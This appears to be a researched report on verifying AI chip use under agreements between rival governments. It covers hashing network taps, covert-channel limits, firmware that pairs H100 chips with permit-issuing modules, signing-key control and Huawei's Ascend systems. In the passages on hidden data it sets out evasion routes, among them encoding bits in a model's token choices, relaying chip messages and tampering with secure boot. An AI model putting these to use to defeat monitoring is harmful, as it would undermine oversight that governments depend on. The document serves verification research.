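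A tap behind the splitter turns the light back into data and computes hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data. Nobody can feasibly work out the original data from a good hash, or find different data that produce the same one. The tap signs the hashes and sends only these to the verifier, while the prover keeps the data. If the verifier later asks for the data behind a particular hash, the prover cannot substitute something else.

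If the verifier receives only hashes, it does not have to store the traffic. Baker and colleagues calculate that a tap on a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in about 10 seconds. The prover still has to keep the data or be able to reproduce them exactly. Cankaya thinks that provers could store everything that passes between a site and the outside world, but not everything that accelerators send each other. The taps would have to randomly sample the traffic between accelerators.

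Cankaya estimates the cost of taps at three places, as a share of the data centre's total cost.

| Links with taps | Main traffic | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Between the site and the outside world | Users' requests, answers, engineers' logins | Under 0.01% |
| Between servers and storage | Training data, saved models | 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between accelerators | Gradients and other intermediate results | 0.2–1.5% |

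Taps at the edge of the site are so cheap because inference sends out very little data compared with the calculation behind it. Cankaya worked through the case of a pod, a group of servers with its own internal network, containing 256 H100s in 32 servers. The figures for its speed come from DeepSeek. Twenty-six of the servers generate text, each producing about 14,800 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or 385,000 in total. In the format that OpenAI uses to stream answers, each token takes up about 250 bytes, so the pod sends out

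385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 megabytes per second

This is 0.77 gigabits a second, which a cheap 10-gigabit network card could handle. Each H100 contributes about 0.4 megabytes a second, less than a hundred-thousandth of what its own network card can send.

For a site with 200,000 chips, Cankaya allowed for 100 times as much traffic, because answers to users are only part of what crosses the boundary. That would require 150 field-programmable gate arrays (chips whose circuits can be configured after manufacture) and 300 transceivers, which convert between light and electrical signals. These parts would still cost only about $885,000, compared with about $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1, the comparable data centre in Cankaya's estimate. The estimate leaves out guards, inspections and the computers that would analyse the evidence, so the full cost of verification would be higher.

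Deutsche Börse, which runs the German stock exchange, already uses dozens of similar devices to capture and timestamp trading traffic. The exchange can trust its own equipment. But under an agreement between rival governments, one government's tap would sit inside the other's data centre and handle its secrets, so each side would need protection from the other.

### One request through the reference architecture

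*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a complete verification system for rival governments. Naci Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The paper is a working draft, and Cankaya asks engineers and security specialists for corrections. He wants the retrofit to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to deploy.

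According to Cankaya, the hardest violation to detect is the secret use of a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, such as fraud. Measuring a site's total computation would not reveal it, so the system has to collect evidence that can identify each run of a model.

Suppose a user sends a question to a model on a monitored pod whose only connection to the outside is a tapped link. The question and the answer both travel over this link. The tap records a continuous stream of bytes, without distinguishing the question or answer from other users' requests, file transfers and engineers' remote logins.

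The tap hashes the stream in groups of packets and sends the hashes out over a fibre. Because the tap is the verifier's device and handles the prover's confidential data, it might also leak some of that data to the verifier over this fibre. A splitter therefore gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the tap has sent nothing else. Even the last digits of a timestamp could carry hidden information, so the tap leaves timestamps out and both parties record when the hashes arrive.

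The light could also carry a hidden signal in its wavelength or timing. To remove any such signal, the prover's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and sends the hashes out again as new light. The prover could change the hashes during this step, so another splitter returns a copy of the new light signal to the verifier's device, which compares it with the original.

The prover stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of what each range of hashes represents. For example, the prover might record that the hashes between two given times represent the answer to a particular request.

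Suppose the verifier later picks hashes at random, and they include the ones covering this question and answer. The verifier sends its selection over a physically one-way link to a small group of isolated computers inside the prover's site. The prover must then supply the original data, the matching part of the manifest and the technical details needed to repeat the calculation.

The isolated group consists of at least three sets of computers, each with different hardware and software. The prover trusts one set, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each set rebuilds the question and answer from the raw data, checks the data against the hashes, and reruns the declared model to see whether it gives the same answer. It then checks that the exchange follows the rules, for example that the model is on a permitted list.

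The computers compare their verdicts and release a result only if they agree. If they find nothing wrong, the verifier may receive only a list of the hashes they examined. If they find a violation, the result can identify the hashes of the suspicious data. In either case, the verifier does not receive the text of the question or the answer.

A prover that cannot produce data matching a hash fails the challenge. If the repeated calculation gives a different answer, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, and the parties have to investigate. They must do the same if the three sets of computers disagree. The verifier's computers could be programmed to disagree as a signal to their owner, leaking one bit each time, so the parties would set a limit on disagreements in advance.

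Under this design, neither government has to trust a chip supplied by the other. Cankaya considers this essential, noting that arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Both sides still have to trust some parts, such as splitters and one-way links, but these are simple enough to inspect.

Storing the original data could be harder than the cost estimate suggests. If the 200,000-chip site produced 100 times the expected traffic, the prover would have to keep about 650 petabytes a day. It would probably have to regenerate much of this on demand, and a single wrong bit would change the hash. According to Cankaya, unpublished research has demonstrated network software that can reproduce its traffic bit for bit across several machines. Cankaya also lists the real mix of traffic at the edge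 of an AI data centre as an open question.

### What could leave a pod unnoticed

The tap does not observe the calculations inside the pod. Cankaya argues that, in principle, it doesn't have to, because an owner can use the pod only by exchanging data with it across the tapped link. This partly answers the objection that outer taps miss most of the traffic, since the verifier tries to establish only that nothing unexplained came out, not to reconstruct everything the chips did.

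In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to a whole data centre, with hashing taps on every wire to the outside that carries information. They aim to make it infeasible for an owner to smuggle the results of secret work out through those wires.

An owner might hide a message in permitted traffic by encoding it in packet header fields that the owner can vary freely, or in the intervals between packets. A device called an active warden removes such messages by rewriting the headers and changing the timing. Researchers at Rice University built one, NetWarden, from a programmable network switch. Cankaya thinks an agreement between rivals would probably need a version with its logic fixed in hardware, which nobody had built by June 2026.

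With wardens in place, Cankaya roughly estimates that hidden messages could still carry about 100 bits a second. At that rate, smuggling out a 100-gigabyte model would take 250 years. But the same rate allows about a megabyte of text a day, which could be enough for an owner who wants short answers from a forbidden model, such as military plans or a weapon design. The taps are therefore much better at stopping the theft of a secretly trained model than at stopping its secret use inside the pod. Cankaya calls the amount of hidden traffic the most important unknown in deciding whether taps on the outer links are sufficient.

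An owner could also hide data in the answers sent to users. A language model usually chooses at random among several likely next tokens, and the owner could use these choices to encode a message. Exact re-execution would expose this, but if the check left the owner a free choice between two tokens each time, every token could carry one hidden bit. The 256-chip pod could then send out 385,000 hidden bits a second, enough to leak the 100-gigabyte model in 24 days.

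A 2026 proposal, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, describes a way to measure how much data an accelerator's owner could hide in its outputs. The verifier picks an output at random and asks the owner to show how well a permitted calculation predicts it from the recorded inputs. The better the prediction, the less hidden data the output could contain.

The limit on hidden traffic does little if data can leave the pod by another route. A technician carrying a storage drive out of the building could remove in minutes data that would take centuries to send secretly through the tapped link. Cankaya's draft calls for sensors that detect suspicious radio or acoustic signals, and for continuous monitoring of everyone who enters and the equipment they touch.

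### Pods for inference and clusters for training

A boundary around a few hundred chips suits inference because the chips that share the work on an answer can all sit inside it. DeepSeek, for example, uses groups of 4 servers to process prompts and groups of 18 to generate text, and both fit within a 32-server pod. The heavy traffic between accelerators therefore never reaches the tap. The data that crosses the boundary is mostly text, instructions and files, which are also the easiest to interpret.

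Training a large model involves many more chips, which usually exchange gradients at every step. Suppose each pod trains its own copy of a model with 100 billion parameters and stores each gradient value in two bytes. To combine its gradients with those of other pods, it has to send at least 200 gigabytes per step. The inference pod would take 35 minutes to send that much text.

A verifier could exploit this difference by giving each pod a narrow link. At 10 gigabits a second, sending 200 gigabytes takes 160 seconds, so the owner could not efficiently combine pods for ordinary large-scale training. This form of gating would need no cooperation from the chips, but it would last only as long as the verifier could stop the owner from connecting another cable. A single pod of 256 chips could still train a model by itself, but it would need 448 days to match the chip time of DeepSeek's V3 run.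 The restriction would also be weaker against training methods that exchange data less often, and Baker and colleagues note the growing success of training spread over many smaller clusters.

If an agreement permits some large training runs, the verifier needs a different arrangement. It could draw the boundary around the entire training cluster, which keeps the gradients inside but leaves thousands of chips behind one set of taps. Or it could keep the smaller pods and tap the fast links that connect them to each other and to storage, probably by random sampling. The verifier could then see that pods were exchanging gradients and check pieces of the calculation, but it would need more expensive taps.

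Some hardware leaves no useful place for taps between pods. Google can connect more than 9,000 TPUs in one pod, and Cankaya points out that an entire frontier training run could therefore take place without leaving the pod. Optical splitters cannot tap the copper links between accelerators in Nvidia's NVL72, but some of Huawei's Ascend systems use optical links between chips.

Larger boundaries avoid the need for a separate device on every accelerator. If the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 were all H100s in pods of 256, the verifiers would have to secure 62,500 boundaries.

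### Encrypted traffic

Baker and colleagues also object that taps are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the prover shares the keys, which could weaken the prover's security. A hash of encrypted data proves which bytes crossed the link, but the verifier cannot tell from it whether those bytes contained an answer to a user or part of a secret model.

Cankaya replies that encryption is often a smaller problem than this. Cloud companies usually decrypt users' requests at an outer part of their network, before the data reach the AI data centre, so much of the traffic at the site's boundary is already readable. A company that encrypts its internal traffic holds the keys, so it could release them to the isolated computers after the session ends, when nobody can use them to read new traffic.

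This solution fails if the keys exist only inside the chips' protected hardware, where even the server's owner cannot read them. The H100's confidential-computing mode works this way for data on the PCIe link. A verifier's network card would not solve the problem either, because it could not read data that the accelerator had already encrypted.

Baker and colleagues suggest two solutions. If the hardware allows it, the prover could disclose keys to chips that remain under its supervision. Otherwise, it could leave the confidential mode off during normal operation and use it only for occasional tests on a small part of the hardware. The second option would again leave tenants unprotected against the cloud provider. Cankaya expects encrypted links between accelerators to become more common, so the conflict may be worse for newer chips than for the H100.

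The prediction test in *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* takes a different approach. The verifier's interlock records commitments to the encrypted traffic, and the prover must show that the selected output follows from a permitted calculation. The interlock does not need the keys, but the prover must be able to link the encrypted record to that calculation.

### Prototypes and tests

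The reference architecture was still only a design in June 2026. Engineers have built many of its parts, including splitters, capture devices and the Rice University warden, for other purposes. They have yet to show that the parts work together when one government operates the data centre and another has to rely on the results.

Amodo Design, an engineering company, has compared kinds of tap for AI data centres by their effects on signal strength, reliability and delay. It is also investigating whether passive splitters work under realistic conditions at 53 to 112 billion symbols a second. A splitter divides the light, so each receiver gets less, and the link may need an amplifier, which could add noise. Many existing links also use multimode fibre, whose wide core lets light take several paths. Cankaya expects that operators would probably have to replace their transceivers before a splitter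 would work on these links.

The results will determine whether verifiers can tap the links to storage and between accelerators quickly and at a realistic cost. Taps at the edge of a site depend less on these results, because the traffic there is light enough for a device that receives each signal and retransmits it. If such a device fails on a pod's only link, the pod cannot serve users, and Cankaya estimates that a pod could earn about $100,000 a day. Cankaya recommends starting with a small demonstration on inference alone, which engineers could build from off-the-shelf components.

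## Vendor firmware updates that pair a chip with a module

Sensors and taps don't change how a chip works, so its owner can remove them and keep computing. A firmware update, however, could make an H100 sign reports about its own computations, or run only while a verifier's module authorized it. Petrie (2024) estimated in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* that a basic version could be ready within a year. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in verification hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work.

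### Why the update has to come from the vendor

Because of secure boot, the H100 runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. When Nvidia releases a new version, it computes a hash of the file and signs the hash with a private key. The chip holds the matching public key in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. At start-up, a small program built into the chip hashes the firmware and checks the result against the signature. If anyone has changed one bit, the check fails and the firmware does not run. An outside engineer could write working pairing firmware for the H100, but the chip would not load it without Nvidia's signature.

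*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of the security of Nvidia's confidential computing, describes the stages of the check. First, a security controller outside the main processor and a read-only program inside it both check the firmware of an on-chip security processor. Once that processor is running, Nvidia's driver instructs it to start the GPU System Processor (GSP), which handles communication between the chip and the driver. The GSP's firmware normally comes in the same package as the driver, so Nvidia already has a routine way to deliver new firmware to chips in use.

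A signature does not expire, so secure boot alone would let an owner go back to an older firmware version. Rollback protection prevents this. The chip stores the lowest version number it may load, in memory where that number can only increase. Petrie quotes a product brief in which Nvidia attributes both functions to the security controller of the H100 NVL, the plug-in card version of the chip. The controller authenticates the firmware before the processor can start. The card therefore already contains a device that can stop the processor from starting, but the device checks only the firmware, and only at start-up.

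### What a pairing could reuse

Nvidia's *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI* describes several other features that a pairing would need. Nvidia burns a unique private key into the fuses of each H100 during manufacture. It keeps the matching public key and uses it to issue a certificate for that chip. A module could check the certificate to confirm that it was connected to a genuine H100 and to identify which one.

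The chip also records a hash of each part of its firmware as that part loads, and it signs the hashes in an attestation report. A tenant can compare the report with Nvidia's reference values through an online service. A site without an internet connection can make the comparison locally, although its list of revoked certificates may be out of date. Attestation lets an outsider challenge the chip, but a pairing would also need the chip to challenge the module and act on the response.

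Designers could also build on the H100's confidential-computing mode. In this mode, the chip sets up an encrypted session with the driver, which runs in a protected area of the host processor. A module could use the same protocol. The mode also shows that an H100 can store a setting that changes its behavior after a reset. But the owner can switch the mode on or off with a command from the host or the management controller. A paired mode would be useless if the owner could switch it off the same way.

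The pairing code could run on a processor already in the chip. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 small cores based on RISC-V, an open instruction set. Some of these cores make up the GPU System Processor (GSP), which can access everything in the chip, including the memory controllers.

Older chips have fewer of these features. The A100 generation has encrypted firmware and a way to revoke old versions, but Nvidia did not introduce measured start-up or the on-chip root of trust (the hardware that attestation depends on) until the H100.

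### A hypothetical pairing protocol

Petrie's design is a form of offline licensing, in which a chip stops working unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. The licence is a small signed file that contains the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The chip checks the file, records the licence number so the owner cannot reuse the licence, and counts down the allowance as it runs. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops and checks for another licence. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long a chip is in use.

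He also describes a variant for chips that cannot securely record old licences. At start-up the chip sends out a request containing a random number, and the regulator signs a reply to that request. If a module in the server takes the regulator's place, the result is a pairing. It could work as follows:

1. The owner installs the new firmware and raises the minimum version number. The chip attests to both changes.
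2. The verifier enrols the module by giving the chip the module's public key. The module receives the chip's certificate.
3. The chip generates a random number, the challenge, and sends it to the module with the chip's identity.
4. The module checks whether the owner is meeting the agreed conditions. If so, it signs a permit containing the chip's identity, the challenge and an allowance of clock cycles.
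5. The chip checks the signature, the identity and the challenge. If all three are correct, it sets its counter to the allowance and accepts work.
6. Before the counter reaches zero, the chip issues a new challenge. If no valid permit arrives in time, the chip slows down or stops.

The challenge prevents the owner from reusing old permits or stockpiling new ones, because the chip accepts only a permit that matches its current number. The permit expires after a set number of clock cycles, so the chip does not need a reliable calendar clock. An owner who pauses the chip's clock to delay expiry also pauses its work.

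The owner's host software can carry all of these messages. It could not forge them without the module's private key, and if it blocked them, the chip would stop.

Nvidia would probably distribute the same firmware to every chip, but each chip needs a different module key, which complicates enrolment. Petrie places the regulator's public key inside the firmware file, where Nvidia's signature protects it. A pairing could use the verifier's key in the same way. The verifier would sign a short certificate linking one chip to one module, and the chip would check this certificate each time it started. If a module broke, the verifier could issue a certificate for its replacement, but the chip would need a way to reject the old certificate.

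| Step | Already on the H100 | New firmware | Hardware that may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar older firmware | Secure boot and rollback protection | The pairing firmware itself | None known |
| Enrol the module | Identity key and certificate for the chip | Code that accepts a module's key | Secure memory to record the current module |
| Issue a challenge | Signing and key negotiation for encrypted sessions | Code that challenges a module | None known |
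| Sign a permit | Nothing, since this happens in the module | None | The module |
| Check the permit | Signature checks at start-up | Code that checks permits during operation | None known |
| Slow or stop at expiry | Clock counters and speed control | A meter connected to the speed control | Tamper-resistant circuits for metering and stopping |

The last step is the most doubtful. Petrie warns that an owner might interfere with the meter, use the chip in a way that avoids the check, or disable the stopping mechanism. Firmware could compare several clocks and cancel the permit if they disagreed. How well this would work on an H100 depends on circuit details that Nvidia does not publish.

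Petrie roughly estimates that engineers could develop a proof of concept for licensing firmware in three months and a more robust version in six. He thinks the work would probably be simpler than the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some of its chips in 2021, because licensing firmware does not have to recognise different workloads. These estimates cover the chip's firmware but not a module.

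A working pairing would not prove that the module was near the chip. An owner could leave the module in an inspected building, move the chip elsewhere and relay the messages over the internet. If the module approved the chip based on normal power readings from the building, it would be approving a chip it no longer measured. To prevent this, the verifier would have to seal the module and chip together or require replies faster than a distant chip could deliver them.

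### How long a permit should last

Unlike a sensor or a tap, a pairing would still limit use of the chips after a government openly left an agreement. If technicians removed the modules, the chips would run only until their permits expired. Longer permits would let the government do more work before the chips stopped.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. At 1.8 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100, it lasts

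10¹⁵ / (1.8 × 10⁹) ≈ 556,000 seconds, or 6.4 days

Suppose a government removes the modules from 100,000 paired H100s. If the renewal times are evenly spread, the average chip has half its permit period left. Together the chips could still run for about 320,000 chip-days, nearly three times the 115,000 that DeepSeek used to train V3. One-hour permits would leave about 2,100 chip-days, less than 2% of the V3 run.

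Short permits make the owner depend more on the modules' reliability. If each module failed once in ten years on average, a cluster of 2,048 chips would have a failure about every 1.8 days. With one-hour permits, technicians would have less than an hour to replace the module before its chip stopped and possibly interrupted the whole training run. An agreement could allow a spare module to take over, but every spare is another device that can approve the chip.

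Licences issued in advance cannot easily be this short. The safest place to record used licence numbers is in fuses, which the chip can blow but not restore. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If each licence used one of 100 bits, a chip with five years of service left would need licences lasting at least 18 days. A challenge avoids this problem because the chip has to store the challenge only until the permit arrives.

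### Reporting, location and permission

A firmware update can pair a chip with a module without making the chip need permission to run. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat workload reporting, location checks and licensing as separate mechanisms in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. They note that software updates may be enough for some mechanisms if the chip already has features such as secure boot. The requirements for a legacy chip differ greatly among the three.

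Signed reporting is the least demanding update. New firmware could add totals such as clock cycles or operations to the H100's attestation report. It could also report the clock speed, which Kimpson and colleagues needed to tighten their energy accounting but could not get from a power meter. A running total that survived a restart would be especially useful, because the verifier could subtract the declared work from it. But Nvidia disables the H100's performance counters in the main confidential-computing mode, since they could leak information about a tenant's work. The new firmware would therefore have to report only totals too coarse to reveal that information.

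Petrie and Aarne describe software that the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are developing to produce signed records of how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the host processor and the GPU sign a record of the software present at the start. A temporary key signs the code and data that the developer loads later. An auditor with detailed logs can check whether they match the signatures. The record covers only the work that the developer chooses to run with the software, because the same chip can run other code before or afterwards.

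Location reporting depends on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures the time until the reply. If the reply takes t seconds, the chip can be no farther away than

c × t / 2

where c is about 300,000 kilometres a second. A reply to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres, too close for it to be in mainland China. An owner can delay the reply and make the chip appear farther away, but cannot make it appear closer if only that chip can sign the answer. Every millisecond the chip spends on the signature adds 150 kilometres to the radius, so the servers have to be fairly close to the data centres.

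*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends country-level location checks as a measure chipmakers could introduce immediately. The checks would help inspectors find diverted chips, but would not show what a chip was computing or whether its user was in another country.

Making the chip need a licence to run would require the full protocol, including the doubtful circuits for metering and stopping, but it could make reporting much harder to avoid. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an authority could issue each new licence only after auditors received evidence about the previous period's work. An owner who ran undeclared code and withheld the record would then lose the use of the chip.

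### Nvidia's existing software

Nvidia has released reporting software and announced a form of location checking, but it has done neither for a feature that makes a chip need permission to run. In December 2025, it announced an optional service for data centre operators to monitor their GPUs. The service became generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence, free of charge (Nvidia, 2026). The customer installs a small open-source program, called an agent, on each server's host. The agent collects readings such as power, temperature, utilisation and errors, and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service.

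Fleet Intelligence can also check a chip's integrity. The agent requests signed firmware measurements from the GPU and forwards them to Nvidia's attestation service. The service compares them with reference values Nvidia creates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or fail. The check runs once a day or on demand.

The integrity check does not cover the H100. According to Nvidia, Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper chips, including the H100, but supports attestation only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. The H100 can attest to its firmware in confidential-computing mode, so the limit may come from the service rather than the chip. For now, an H100's readings reach Nvidia unsigned, through software that the owner controls. The telemetry that Rahman and Tajdari used to detect hidden training has the same weakness.

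An Nvidia official said in TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* that the location feature uses the chip's confidential-computing functions together with the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to introduce it on Blackwell chips and was looking for ways to support Hopper and A100-generation chips.

Participation was voluntary at first. Jacobs argued in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the service was unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia still did not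 automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They will have to use Fleet Intelligence to confirm the identity and location of their chips when the US Commerce Department audits them. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. If they were all H100s, 100,000 GPUs would be 0.5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

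Nvidia's announcement left out details that determine how useful the requirement would be for older chips. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that nobody yet knows when the requirement will begin, which chip generations it covers or what will happen to companies that refuse. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia also did not explain how it would verify location during an audit. Besides using the software, Nvidia will continue to inspect chips at customers' sites after delivery.

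Fleet Intelligence's agent only reads data and cannot change how a GPU operates, so it cannot gate a chip. Nvidia also opposes the idea on principle. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports Nvidia's view that chips do not have, and should not need, switches that disable them remotely without the user's consent. A pairing could work without a remote connection, because the module is on site, but the owner would still depend on someone else's approval.

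### Chips that never take the update

An H100 does not need to contact Nvidia to keep working, so an owner who leaves today's firmware in place can use the chip for as long as the hardware lasts. Rollback protection does not prevent this, because it blocks older firmware only after the owner has raised the minimum version. Owners who expect to break the agreement are the most likely to refuse a pairing.

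If the permits expired, an owner whose chip had the pairing firmware could not later withdraw without losing the use of the chip. CNAS adds that an expiring licence would force owners to keep their chips updated, so that the vendor could repair security flaws. Expiry would not affect chips that never received the firmware, because they have no permit.

Petrie suggests several ways to get owners to install the update. A government could require it by law or make it easier for companies that comply to buy chips in future, and the manufacturer could make the warranty conditional on it. A cloud company that buys new chips every year would have good reason to agree, but a government that already had enough chips for a secret project and did not need support from Nvidia would have little to lose by refusing.

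An international agreement could set a date by which every declared chip must attest that it is running the pairing firmware. After that date, refusing to provide the attestation would itself be a violation, and the verifier could identify the chips involved without opening a server. The obligation would cover only chips on the verifier's list, not smuggled ones, so a reliable chip registry is essential.

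Other vendors would have to prepare their own updates, because a pairing written for the H100 would not run on Google's TPUs, for example. Public information about the security features of AI chips is limited.

### Control of the signing key

In an agreement between rival governments, Nvidia could use its private signing key to release firmware that ignored the module, and every H100 would accept it. The US government might order the company to do this for American data centres, or to sign firmware that disabled chips in China. Petrie points out that a thief could also misuse a stolen key, and that an employee could insert a hidden weakness into firmware that Nvidia then signed. The verifier would also depend on Nvidia to issue the chips' certificates, maintain the list of revoked ones and publish the reference values for attestation.

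To reduce this dependence, the parties could require several signatures on each permit. Petrie proposes this to protect against the theft of a regulator's key and mentions a two-thirds majority as an option. If a permit needs k of n signatures, k dishonest signers can approve a violation, and n − k + 1 can shut down a compliant owner by refusing to sign. When two of three signatures are required, two signers can do either. If all three are required, any one signer can stop the chips. Baker and colleagues also recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action, because a verification system that can disable chips is open to abuse.

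Parties that share control over permits would have to share control over firmware as well. The firmware contains the rule that a permit needs two signatures, so whoever holds the firmware key can sign new firmware that removes the rule.

Cryptographers can split a signing key into shares so that several holders can jointly produce an ordinary signature. An H100 could not distinguish this signature from one made by Nvidia alone, so the method might work on existing chips without hardware changes. However, Nvidia has had the complete key for years and could not prove that it had destroyed every copy. A new key generated jointly by the parties would be safer. The H100 NVL supports key revocation, but it is unclear whether existing chips could accept a replacement key from an outside body.

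Joint control would also slow down firmware fixes. If Nvidia found a security flaw, it could not release the fix until the other signers agreed, and a government that wanted to exploit the flaw could delay its approval. The parties would probably need an emergency procedure, but any such procedure would give someone a faster way to change the firmware.

Attestation offers a partial safeguard when Nvidia keeps the key. If the company secretly signed firmware that ignored the module, that firmware's hash would differ from the agreed version's. The chip's next signed report would show the difference, unless the hardware that produces the report had also been made to report false hashes.

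### Inspecting the firmware and the chip

Both sides would want to examine the pairing firmware before relying on it. The Fleet Intelligence agent is open source, but it runs on the host, and the firmware inside the chip is proprietary. Nvidia has been encrypting firmware since before the H100, so an outsider cannot simply read the file. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes part of the start-up sequence as opaque because it happens inside the hardware.

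Nvidia could let auditors from each side read the source code and build the firmware themselves. If the build process always produced an identical file, the auditors could compare its hash with the one in the chip's attestation. Petrie recommends that independent researchers also try to break the design, because a manufacturer has an interest in keeping costs and disruption low. Testing before release is especially important because if Nvidia signs a version with a flaw, an owner can keep using it on any chip whose minimum version number is low enough to allow it.

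Inspecting source code does not show whether the chip follows it. Petrie and Aarne note that the security logic on Nvidia's small on-chip cores appears to be formally verified, meaning that someone has mathematically proved that it meets its specification. A rival government would still want to know that the circuits in its data centre matched the design Nvidia had verified. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scan of a finished chip with its design files as an open research problem.

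Attackers have also physically tampered with some devices to defeat their start-up checks, and Petrie and Aarne warn that secure boot does not fully resist such attacks. Nvidia added some countermeasures before the H100, but CNAS cautions that manufacturers do not usually design commercial security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

Petrie replies that such an attack could require expensive equipment and would be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Random inspections would make the attack harder, as they would for replaced network cards, but only if inspectors could recognise an altered chip. An ordinary H100 server has no tamper-evident enclosure, so an inspector might open it and see no sign of the alteration.

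## Huawei's Ascend fleet and the consent of two vendors

Pairing a verification module with an accelerator requires firmware that only the chip's vendor can sign, and an agreement between the United States and China would need signed firmware from at least two vendors. Nvidia designed most of the accelerators in American data centres. Chinese companies increasingly buy Ascend accelerators from Huawei, a Chinese electronics company under US trade restrictions. Each vendor answers to one of the two governments, which would be checking on each other.

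### How many Ascend chips there are

The Ascend 910B has a single compute die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Its successor, the 910C, joins two dies in one package. Engineers from Huawei and the AI company SiliconFlow measured the 910C's performance on DeepSeek's R1 model. Their results, reported in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), imply a peak of about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, roughly three-quarters of an H100's.

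The production figures in the press are leaked targets, not counts of finished chips. MEXC News' *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, twice its 2025 output. Huawei hoped for up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend range, including some already in stock. If each 910C counts as three-quarters of an H100, the 2026 target for that chip would equal about 450,000 H100s, and the 2025 output would equal about 1% of the world's stock at the end of that year.

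By May 2026 Huawei had a different target, about 750,000 units of a newer chip, the Ascend 950PR, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. The two targets date from different times and may draw on the same factory capacity, so adding them would be a mistake. SMIC, the 950PR's Chinese manufacturer, gets far fewer working dies from each wafer than TSMC does. In September Huawei admitted that it still could not meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

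Sales figures are also uncertain. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, claims that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, but the company concedes that Nvidia's share of that market is hard to establish, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). A reasonable guess is that Huawei makes several hundred thousand to about a million accelerators a year, and no public source shows where they are.

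Huawei is also releasing new chips faster. It has brought the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by nine months. A shorter schedule leaves designers less time to add support for a verification module before production starts, so the legacy fleet will keep growing.

### Inside a CloudMatrix 384

Huawei sells the 910C in a system called the CloudMatrix 384, which connects 384 accelerators and 192 host processors closely enough to work as one computer. Twelve of its 16 racks hold 48 servers in total, each with eight accelerators, and the other four hold the switches that connect the servers.

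In an ordinary H100 server, each accelerator's fastest links reach only the seven others on its baseboard. Huawei extended its equivalent of NVLink, the Unified Bus (UB), across all 16 racks. Each server's board has seven UB switch chips with 16 links each to the switch racks, for a total of 112 links per server and 5,376 in the whole system. Together, a server's links can carry as much UB traffic as its processors can send. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth between two accelerators falls by less than 3% when they are in different servers.

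Optical links carry data between racks. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) describes the system as 100% optics and 0% copper. That description fits the cables that leave each server, but it can hardly include the short connections on the server's board between the accelerators and the seven switch chips.

The optical links would help a verifier who wants to use passive splitters, which need no firmware from Huawei. If a job runs on all 384 accelerators and each sends the same amount of data to every other, about 98% of the traffic crosses a fibre, because 376 of an accelerator's 383 partners are in other servers. Splitters on a CloudMatrix could therefore expose most of the traffic of a large job, although they would miss a job that stayed within one server. In an H100 server, at most about 10% of an accelerator's bandwidth to other devices passes through the network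 card.

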